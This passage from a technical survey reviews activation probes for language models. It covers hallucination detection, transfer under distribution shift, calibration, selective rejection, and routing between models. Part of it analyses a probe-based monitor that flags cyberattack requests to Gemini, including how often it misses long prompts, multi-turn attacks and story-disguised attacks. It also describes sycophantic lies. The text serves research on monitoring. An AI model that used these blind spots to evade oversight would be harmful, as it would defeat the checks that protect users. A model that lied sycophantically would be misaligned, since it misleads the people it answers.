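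The attention method in that comparison is CLAP, from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025). CLAP is more elaborate than the formula above. It treats the shrunken vectors from all the layers as a sequence of tokens, adds a token to collect information, and passes the sequence through one or two transformer layers of its own. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe has 862,000 to 1.1 million weights.

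Suresh and colleagues report that CLAP generally improves on earlier probes. They tested it on five models' answers to trivia questions, search queries and reasoning problems. Compared with a linear probe on the last layer, CLAP raised the average AUROC by 0.001 to 0.025, depending on the model. But the last layer is a weak baseline. In Lee and colleagues' tests, moving a linear probe from the last layer to the best one raised its AUROC by 0.034, more than CLAP's largest gain. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models, output entropy did better than CLAP (0.697 against 0.681).

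The paper's own ablation also suggests that attention isn't what makes the method work. It compares the method with a probe that shrinks each layer's activations in the same way and then simply joins them. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-7B.

| Method | Weights | Trivia questions | Search queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink and join | 528,000 | 0.827 | 0.870 |
| CLAP, one transformer layer | 862,000 | 0.818 | 0.858 |
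| CLAP, two transformer layers | 1.1 million | 0.820 | 0.866 |

Joining did slightly better with half as many weights. Suresh and colleagues think attention helps most on unfamiliar data, where CLAP beat the best single layer in four of five models.

The training data mattered much more than the probe's design. Suresh and colleagues first trained the probes on each model's most likely answer to each question, then added eight to ten sampled answers per question. On sampled test answers from Llama-7B, the added data raised the last-layer linear probe's AUROC from 0.758 to 0.888 and CLAP's from 0.743 to 0.899.

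Lee and colleagues' result of 0.928 for CLAP may also understate its performance. They ran its official code on prepared answers, which it was not designed for. They also used three-fold cross-validation for CLAP and five-fold for their own method, so CLAP was trained on 67% of the examples and their method on 80%. The gap between the two methods was smaller on the larger datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | LayerMix | CLAP | Gap |
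|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4,135 | 0.942 | 0.896 | 0.046 |
| FaithDial | 5,848 | 0.957 | 0.935 | 0.022 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 20,000 | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.009 |

This is what we would expect if CLAP needed more data to train its many weights, but the three datasets differ in more than size, so they can't confirm that explanation. Neither study shows that attention beats a well-regularised linear probe on the best layer when the training and test data are similar.

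### The Bayesian Linear Lens

Dakhmouche and colleagues combine layers differently, by modelling how activations change from one layer to the next. They apply this method, the Bayesian Linear Lens, to multiple-choice questions, where the model again has a fixed list of answers and a softmax response.

The method divides the training questions into those the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. For each group, it fits a linear regression that predicts the change in every activation from the activations one layer earlier:

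y = w₀ + w·h + ε

where h is the earlier layer's activation vector, y is the change in one activation, and ε is normally distributed noise. The regression is Bayesian, so it produces a distribution over the weights instead of a single best value, and uncertainty about the weights widens the predicted range for y.

For a new question, the method calculates how likely the observed change is under each regression. The feature is the logarithm of the ratio,

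log [p(y | h, right) / p(y | h, wrong)]

which is positive if the change looks more like those on correctly answered questions. A sparse linear regression then selects among these features from all the layers, together with the softmax response, to predict whether the answer is right.

Suppose, for example, that the earlier layer has only one activation, h. The regression for right answers predicts a change of 0.2 + 0.4h, and the one for wrong answers predicts −0.2 + 0.4h. Both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and we ignore any uncertainty about the weights. If h = 2, the predictions are 1.0 and 0.6. If the actual change is 0.9, the log ratio is

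[(0.9 − 0.6)² − (0.9 − 1.0)²] / (2 × 0.2²) = 0.08 / 0.08 = 1

so the observed change is e, or about 2.7, times as likely under the regression for right answers.

Dakhmouche and colleagues trained the method on almost 100,000 questions and tested it on about 14,000 from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. They also tried the same sparse regression on raw activations at the answer token, without the layer-to-layer models. The table gives the AUROC, using the best version of the Lens for each model.

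| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Raw activations | 0.8112 | 0.8289 | 0.7947 | 0.7694 |
| Bayesian Linear Lens | 0.8119 | 0.8291 | 0.7956 | 0.7700 |

The Lens raises the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.650 to 0.829, but for Llama-3.1-8B only from 0.809 to 0.812. In every model, nearly all the improvement comes from reading the raw activations. The Lens's second stage adds between 0.0002 and 0.0009, less than the typical variation between training runs on different parts of the data.

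The worked example suggests why, because its log ratio simplifies to 10y − 4h for any values of h and y, and a linear probe could learn this weighted sum of activations directly. The simplification works whenever the two regressions have the same slopes and the same noise. If either differs, the log ratio also contains squares and products of activations, which a linear probe can't reproduce, but these terms seem to add almost nothing on MMLU.

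The first gain appears to be larger when the softmax response is poorer. Llama's softmax response already ranks its answers well, so there is little to improve, as with the clean labels in the CIFAR experiments. Qwen's ranks its answers badly, and the study doesn't explain why.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of Qwen's gain requires access to activations, because the sparse regression was trained on nearly 100,000 graded answers and the softmax response used none. A black-box classifier trained on the same answers, but given only the probabilities of the four options, would show how much the labels help without activations.

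## What happens when the data change

Researchers usually test a correctness probe on examples held out from its training dataset, which shows how well it ranks new answers of the same kind. When the probe is used, the topic, input length or source of the answers may be different, which statisticians call a distribution shift. The CIFAR meta-model was only partly successful on unfamiliar images, and some probes on language models have done no better than guessing.

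### Directions that belong to one dataset

A linear probe learns a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones in its training examples. That direction might reflect correctness in general, or it might reflect something specific to those examples, such as their topic, their format or how the wrong answers were collected. Testing the probe on examples with the same topic, format and origin can't show which it is.

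Suppose a layer has two activations. The first separates right answers from wrong ones on trivia questions, and the second does so in conversations.

| Dataset | Outcome | Activation | Trivia probe (1, 0) | Conversation probe (0, 1) | Joint probe (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | right | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Trivia | right | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Trivia | wrong | (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
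| Trivia | wrong | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Conversation | right | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Conversation | right | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Conversation | wrong | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Conversation | wrong | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The trivia probe ranks the trivia answers perfectly. In the conversations, it gives the right answers scores of 1 and −1 and the wrong answers the same two scores, so its AUROC is 0.5. The two probes' directions are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But the joint probe ranks both datasets perfectly, so a direction that works for both can exist even when each dataset's own probe fails on the other.

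Lee and colleagues measured these angles for their hallucination probes, using the difference of means as the direction. The average cosine between the directions for TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial was about 0.12 over three models, an angle of 83 degrees. Random directions in a space of this size would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013, so the datasets' directions are slightly more similar than chance would produce. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also reports that detectors trained in one domain fail to generalise to others.

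Lee and colleagues think the directions differ because the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination, such as missing knowledge and exaggeration of a source. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories and found that the two halves' directions had a cosine of 0.85, so a change of topic doesn't have to change the direction much. But the halves also share a format and a collection method, which could explain the high cosine. A better test would compare the same kind of hallucination in two formats.

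A low cosine is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that the ordinary cosine treats all directions equally, although activations hardly vary along most of them. They instead weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data. For probe directions a and b, the weighted cosine is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

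The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 100 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But the second activation varies so little that it barely affects either score, so the weighted cosine is 0.995. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

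Ying and colleagues also measured transfer directly in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained separate probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

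Some of this gap seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Ying and colleagues also trained probes on four of the five kinds of statement and compared the base and chat versions of the 70-billion-parameter model. These probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version.

A direction is also specific to one model. *CHORD* (2026) tested three kinds of hallucination detector on Llama, Qwen and Ministral models whose activation vectors have the same length. Each detector worked well on the model that supplied its training data and was close to guessing on the other two. This is expected, because the hundredth number in one network's vectors need not represent the same thing as the hundredth number in those of a separately trained network.

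### Prepared answers and a model's own answers

Many hallucination benchmarks supply a right and a wrong answer to each question, and the model only reads them. The labels are therefore balanced, and a probe can't use a question's difficulty to tell which answer is right. In deployment, however, a probe usually has to score answers that the model wrote itself.

Lee and colleagues compared prepared answers with the model's own answers in a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 examples from TruthfulQA. On prepared answers, their best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.943. When they used the difference of means from the prepared answers to score the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, which is within the normal range for guessing with this many examples. The directions for the prepared answers and the model's own answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095.

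The fall from 0.943 to 0.477 exaggerates the effect of changing the answers, because the first score comes from a full probe and the second from the difference of means alone. In the base version of the same model, the difference of means scored 0.815 on prepared TruthfulQA answers. A fairer estimate is therefore a fall from about 0.8 to 0.5, which is still too low to be useful.

One possible explanation is that prepared wrong answers often contain words the model was unlikely to produce, and a probe could detect this mismatch between the text and the model's predictions. When the model generates a wrong answer itself, it produces words to which it assigned high probability, so the mismatch mostly disappears. The pilot didn't test this explanation.

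A high score on prepared pairs therefore shows that a probe can detect errors in text the model reads. That could be useful for checking documents, but it isn't evidence that the probe will catch the model's own mistakes. The pilot doesn't show that those mistakes are undetectable, either. Dakhmouche and colleagues' probes, which were trained on models' own trivia answers, scored 0.87 to 0.90. The pilot covers only one model and one dataset, so the size of the gap for other models and datasets is unknown.

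### Short and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts with a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. Averaging over the tokens failed because the request for an attack was such a small part of the text.

Suppose an attack takes up 500 tokens that each score 4, while every other token scores −1. The probe flags a prompt if its pooled score is above zero. The table shows what happens as the prompt grows. For the last row, suppose also that each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an unusually high score.

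| | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.50 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Maximum score | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Relative weight each attack token needs under attention | 0.25 | 4.75 | 450 |
| Chance that a harmless prompt of this length contains a high score | 0.1% | 1% | 59% |

Harmless text lowers the mean score but can't lower the maximum. Attention can keep the average high only if it gives each attack token about 450 times the weight of a harmless one, and training on short prompts doesn't require a probe to learn such a large ratio. The maximum has the opposite weakness, as the last row shows.

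Kramár and colleagues' results show the same trade-off on long prompts.

| Pooling in training | Pooling in use | Attacks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention | 88% | 0% |
| Attention | Maximum | 0% | 44% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0.4% | 8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | Highest window | 3% | 1% |
| Attention, with long prompts included | Attention | 1% | 1% |

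The probes in the first two rows had the same design and training and differed only in how they pooled scores when used, so the activations must have contained a signal of the attack that attention averaged away. The windows work better because one stray token can't easily raise a ten-token average, while an attack is long enough to fill a window. Training on long prompts did about as well as changing the pooling rule, but took much more compute.

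Better pooling did not solve other kinds of shift. The window probe missed 9% of ordinary short attacks, but 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories. Its training data included multi-turn attacks but no disguised ones.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

A confidence score can also measure something different as the questions become less familiar. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They fitted a linear probe jointly with small adjustments to the model's weights, so the model was not frozen.

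They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the original model gave to the right option. They compared it with consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. The table gives three examples with four options, listing the right one first.

| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
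|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on test topics absent from the training data. Whether confidence correlated more strongly with consistency or with accuracy depended on how unfamiliar those topics were. On medical questions from new specialties, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

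This difference did not come from arithmetic itself. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on new arithmetic problems but consistency on science and medicine questions. Confidence also tracked consistency more, and accuracy less, the further a question was from the nearest training questions. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only about a quarter of the variation.

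Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's consistency can be read from its internal state for any question, while its accuracy on a topic has to be learned from answers marked right or wrong. In line with this, they found that consistency tracking appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking, and that it persisted when they read the middle of the network instead of the end, while accuracy tracking mostly disappeared. The account would also explain why Kossen and colleagues' entropy probes did better than correctness probes on unfamiliar tasks.

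A score can therefore miss the errors that a model makes confidently. In the table, a firm wrong answer has the same consistency as a firm right one. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the level of guessing, although its actual accuracy was close to zero on many of them. Someone who used such a score to discard doubtful answers on a new topic would remove hesitant mistakes and keep the firm ones. Semantic entropy would miss the same errors.

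Yax and colleagues think that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model. But their arithmetic results show that detection is sometimes possible, since a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy leaves little room for missed errors. Detection seems to depend on having marked answers to similar questions. All these results come from multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning, so models that reason at length may behave differently.

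### Studies that found useful transfer

Other studies report much smaller losses. Liu and colleagues trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on activations and on features of the output such as token entropy. Training on one group of exam subjects and testing on the other lowered AUROC by at most 0.025. The next table shows the results for TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage. "Transferred" means the classifier was trained on the other dataset.

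| Model and test data | All features, same dataset | All features, transferred | Output features only, transferred | Best untrained output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-7B, CoQA | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.881 | 0.801 | 0.773 |
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.623 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.853 |
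| Llama-3-8B, CoQA | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.716 |

The largest loss is only 0.044. But for Gemma and Llama 3, the transferred classifier is at most 0.010 better than the best output score that needs no training, so most of what transferred in these models could be the uncertainty already visible in the output. That would agree with Yax and colleagues' findings. The Llama 2 results are stronger evidence that activations themselves can transfer, since activations add 0.080 and 0.141 to what the output features achieve.

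Klassert trained boosted trees on activations and tested how well they transferred between two sets of programming problems. Classifiers trained on BigCodeBench, whose problems require software libraries, scored 0.73 to 0.84 on the more algorithmic problems of LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for classifiers trained on LiveCodeBench itself. Classifiers trained on LiveCodeBench scored only 0.58 to 0.69 on BigCodeBench, but even those trained on BigCodeBench scored poorly on it. These figures are slightly too high because Klassert reports the best of six choices of token for each test.

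One of these classifiers had an AUROC of 0.82 on LiveCodeBench, although the best score for the same model on the classifier's training benchmark was 0.68. The new data were easier to classify. To measure how much a probe loses in transfer, we therefore have to compare it with a probe trained on the new data rather than with its score on the training benchmark.

Two differences from Lee and colleagues' work should help transfer in both studies. The models wrote their own answers in both training and testing, so there was no change from prepared to generated text. The labels also meant nearly the same thing throughout, for example that a program passed its tests, while what counts as a hallucination varies across Lee and colleagues' datasets. Decision trees might help too, but neither study isolates their effect.

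### More varied data and different labels

In the worked example, a probe trained on both datasets could rank the examples in each. Ying and colleagues found the same in Llama-3.3-70B. A single linear probe trained on all their domains, including sycophantic lies, did about as well in each domain as the best individual probe. Every test domain was also in the training data, so the result shows that a shared direction exists but doesn't show whether the probe would work in a new domain.

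In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer from a single dataset by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. Both right and wrong answers appeared with each word equally often, so a probe that detected only an answer's length or style would do no better than chance.

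They trained small neural networks as probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval questions and on PopQA, which contains questions about obscure subjects. The table compares their labels with ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-2-2B | True/False | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
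| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | True/False | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | True/False | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

The new labels improved five of the six transfer results and raised the average over all six by 0.05. For Gemma and Llama, they improved transfer but lowered the score on TriviaQA, as we would expect if the ordinary probes had relied on cues specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may explain some of the improvement.

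The labels don't remove every shortcut either. If right answers tend to be short, a non-linear probe can learn that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. This is the XOR problem again. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the added word with its information about the answer. The problem may also explain why non-linear probes beat linear ones in five of the six transfer tests.

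Bhandari and colleagues also show that a test on familiar data can miss a loss of transfer. When they reduced Gemma's activations from 2,304 numbers to 64, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.759 to 0.719 on TriviaQA, but from 0.653 to 0.585 on PopQA. With 16 numbers, the probe still scored 0.688 on TriviaQA but had no detectable signal on PopQA.

### A small sample from the new domain

Lee and colleagues adapted their probes with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset. For Mistral-7B, the adapted probes scored between 0.641 and 0.746 and averaged 0.703, while probes trained fully on the new datasets averaged 0.931. Most of the gap remains after adaptation, although Lee and colleagues describe the result as rapid recovery.

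Training a new probe might work better than adapting an old one. Aiersilan's probe for another version of Mistral-7B was trained on only 280 TruthfulQA examples and scored 0.904, while Lee and colleagues' adapted probes scored 0.694 and 0.716 on the same benchmark. The studies used different models and test procedures, so they don't provide a direct comparison of the two approaches. But an old direction at nearly right angles to the new one is a poor starting point, and LayerMix would only average several such directions.

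### Artificial uncertainty

Probes on language models can have too few errors to learn from, as the image meta-models did. If a model answers nearly all the training questions correctly, its probe may be overconfident on harder ones. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, weakened three models before recording their activations on 1,000 easy questions. They used either dropout, which randomly switched off parts of the attention layers, or unlearning, which changed the model's weights to make it worse at science questions it could already answer.

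They then applied the probes to the original, undamaged models on two sets of hard questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The next table averages the results over the three models, both datasets, and probes that read activations before and after the answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

| Model used to train the probe | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
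|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| With dropout | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| After unlearning | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 cases but lowered AUROC in six. It therefore makes probes less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On easy questions, dropout usually made the Brier score worse. On one easy set, where Phi-4 answered 98% of questions correctly, dropout raised the calibration error of its pre-answer probe from 0.065 to 0.267. Unlearning, by contrast, matched or improved the Brier score on easy questions in five of six cases.

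Even the improved scores on hard questions are poor. If a model is right on a share p of the questions, giving every answer a probability of p produces a Brier score of p(1 − p). Llama-3.1-8B was right on 25% of the GPQA questions, so this constant probability would score 0.19, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.23 of its better dropout probe. The dropout probes beat the constant probability in only two of the 12 cases.

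The comparison is slightly unfair, because Hager and colleagues assume that no labelled hard questions are available, and the constant score requires knowing p. But an estimate of p from 100 labelled answers would typically be off by at most about five percentage points, adding only about 0.002 to the Brier score. A small labelled sample could therefore correct the average confidence more easily than either method, although a constant score can't rank the answers.

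## Using the score to reject, defer or route

The simplest way to act on a confidence score is to choose a threshold and withhold every answer that scores below it. The system can then refuse to answer, defer the case to a person, or route it to a stronger model. Coverage is the share of cases that the system still answers itself, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model has answered ten questions, six of them correctly:

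| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

Without a threshold, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. A threshold of 0.65 keeps eight answers, two of them wrong, so coverage is 80% and risk is 25%. A threshold of 0.92 keeps only the top three, which are all correct, so coverage is 30% and risk is zero. A higher threshold usually lowers the risk, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 removes a correct answer and increases the risk from 17% to 20%.

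### A guaranteed level of risk

Three right answers out of three are weak evidence that the true risk is zero. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the true risk below a target with high probability. The user sets the target and an acceptable chance of failure, δ. The method tries a threshold on a labelled sample and counts the errors, k, among the m accepted cases. It then finds the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

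Σ C(m, j) bʲ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0 to k

The true risk exceeds b with probability at most δ. If there are no errors among the m accepted answers, the formula reduces to b = 1 − δ^(1/m). For the three answers above and δ = 0.05, b is 63%. It would take about 300 accepted answers without an error to lower b to 1%.

The method tries a lower threshold to increase coverage if b is below the target, and a higher one otherwise. Each trial is another chance to get a lucky sample, so the method divides δ by the number of trials, which is 13 for a sample of 5,000. The table shows some results on separate test images, with the softmax response as the score and δ = 0.001. "Top five" counts an answer as right if the true category is among the network's five most likely.

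| Images | Target risk | Test risk | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 4.1% | 45% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| ImageNet, top five | 2% | 1.9% | 59% |

The test risk stayed below the target in every experiment, but the published bounds are lower than the formula gives. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the method accepted about 3,910 of 5,000 labelled images, 31 of which were misclassified. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives a bound of 1.3%, or 1.5% after dividing δ by 13, but Geifman and El-Yaniv report 0.99%. Their 99.9% guarantee therefore applies to a somewhat higher risk than they state.

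The guarantee also requires a labelled sample that neither the base model nor the probe has trained on, because otherwise the bound will be too low. The cases in use must come from the same distribution as the sample, because the formula is valid only if errors are equally likely in both. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR experiment with noisy labels, adding images from new classes raised the white-box model's risk from 5% to 29%. Even without such a change, the guarantee covers only the average over all accepted cases, so a risk of 1% overall could be 5% for one kind of image.

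### Ranking, calibration and isotonic regression

This method needs only a score that ranks well, because it measures the risk at each threshold directly. Calibrated probabilities become necessary when the chance of an error has to be weighed against a cost that varies from case to case. A calibrated score can be compared with the chance of error above which a human check is worthwhile. If the check costs $2, that chance is 10% when a wrong answer would cost $20, and 1% when it would cost $200.

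Isotonic regression turns a ranking into such probabilities. It sorts the answers from lowest score to highest and gives each a value of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Wherever a value is higher than the next, it merges the two into a group and replaces them with their average. It repeats this until no value is higher than the next.

In the example, the values start as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so they merge into a group with an average of 0.5. The sixth and seventh also merge into a group with an average of 0.5. The fifth value, 1, is higher than that average, so it joins their group and raises the average to 0.67.

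| Scores | Outcomes | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.62 | wrong, wrong | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.75 | right, wrong | 0.50 |
| 0.81, 0.86, 0.90 | right, right, wrong | 0.67 |
| 0.93, 0.95, 0.98 | right, right, right | 1 |

A new answer with a score of 0.84 would get a probability of 0.67. The probabilities of 0 and 1 at the ends come from only two and three answers, so they are unreliable. In practice, isotonic regression needs at least hundreds of labelled answers.

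A well-calibrated score isn't necessarily good for choosing which answers to withhold. For Qwen3-8B on the MMLU exam, Dakhmouche and colleagues used isotonic regression to cut the calibration error of the softmax response from 0.258 to 0.013. After the same correction, a sparse probe on the raw activations had a slightly larger error of 0.026. But its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.65 for the softmax response, so the probe would be the better choice for rejecting answers.

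### A cascade with two thresholds

A cascade uses a cheap classifier for the clear cases and an expensive one for the rest. Kramár and colleagues built one to flag requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini. The uncertain quantity here is the probe's own verdict on the request, not whether Gemini's answer is correct. The cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, treat the request as harmless;
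- if it is at or above τ₂, flag it;
- if it is in between, ask a larger model to classify the request.

The thresholds don't have to be the same distance from the probe's usual cut-off, because the two kinds of error aren't equally serious. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily.

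To find good thresholds, their algorithm starts by sending every request to the larger model. It then moves requests to the probe from either end of its ranking, each time choosing the end that adds less error per call avoided. Some of these steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right when the larger model is wrong.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, the cascade deferred about 8% of requests and had a lower weighted error than either Flash alone (2.04%) or the probe alone (2.64%). Deferring a random 8% would have given an error of about 2.6%, so the gain depends on which requests are deferred. It also depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. The probe missed 2% of a set of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), and Flash missed 9%. On attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Flash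 14%.

The cascade cost about one fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request. If all requests had the same length, the 8% deferral rate would put the cost at about one twelfth, and the rate of about 3% given in an appendix would put it at about one thirty-third. The deferred requests may have been shorter than average, but the paper doesn't explain why the actual cost was lower.

The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide, most of them overlap, and Kramár and colleagues appear to have picked the best point on the curve by its test error. The saving is much larger than these uncertainties. This cascade uses an attention probe with a small neural network, but the same rule works with any score.

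### Routing before the answer

A cascade can also decide which model should answer a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this with their probes for success before generation. For each question x, they choose the model i with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ

where p̂ᵢ(x) is the probe's estimate that model i will succeed, ĉᵢ is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters.

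Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1, a strong one costs 1, and λ is 0.2. On a hard question with estimates of 0.70 and 0.92, the values are 0.68 and 0.72, so the strong model answers. On an easy question with estimates of 0.95 and 0.97, the values are 0.93 and 0.77, so the cheap model answers. The rule compares probabilities from different probes, so calibration is important. Lugoloobi and colleagues calibrated theirs with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two parameters and so needs less data than isotonic regression.

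They tested the rule on 5,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with two small models and three reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B. The costs in the table are based on a commercial provider's prices. The "perfect router" has advance information about which models will succeed.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91.4% | $11.78 |
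| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.1, with prompt costs | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Perfect router | 95.7% | $6.37 |

Routing matches the accuracy of the high setting, 92%, at about 70% lower cost. But always using the medium setting also costs about 70% less than the high one and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. The router with λ = 0.2 is 0.3 points more accurate than the medium setting and 12% cheaper. A simpler rule sent a question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the medium setting whenever Qwen's estimated chance of success was below 0.6. This rule matched the medium setting's accuracy at 17% lower cost.

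Results on the other two datasets add little support. On AIME 2025, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router matched the high setting's accuracy (93.3%) at 37% lower cost. The probe for the high setting had an AUROC below 0.4, worse than guessing, but that setting got only two of the 30 questions wrong, too few to measure the AUROC well. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as the high setting (94.5% and 94.4%) at about a fifth of the cost, so the best the router could do was learn to use cheap models.

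A router has to process the question with every candidate model to get each model's activations. This takes much less compute than generating a long answer, so it adds little to the total on MATH, but it would add a larger share for long prompts with short answers. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) uses less compute by taking activations from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and stopping at layer 21 of 28. Simple classifiers on these activations were competitive with more complex routers.

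A system can also let a small model answer first and then check its answer. *HARISSA* (2026), which routes questions among different sizes of a model, found that activations after the answer predict correctness better than those before it. But rejecting an answer wastes all the computation used to generate it, while skipping a model requires only reading the prompt and running the probe. On a server, the system therefore skips its smallest model for most questions. It also fine-tunes the models to predict whether their answers are correct. With frozen models on a local device instead, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on one set of medical questions and 5.5 on another.

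### Running costs

A linear probe adds almost no computation to a model that is already running. A probe that reads an activation vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 additions and multiplications, while a model with 8 billion weights takes roughly 16 billion for each token, two million times as many. Attention probes also take little computation on long texts. Their weighted average is one running total divided by another, so a program can update both totals at each new token without storing the earlier activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to classify the same requests.

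### Keeping a probe working after an update

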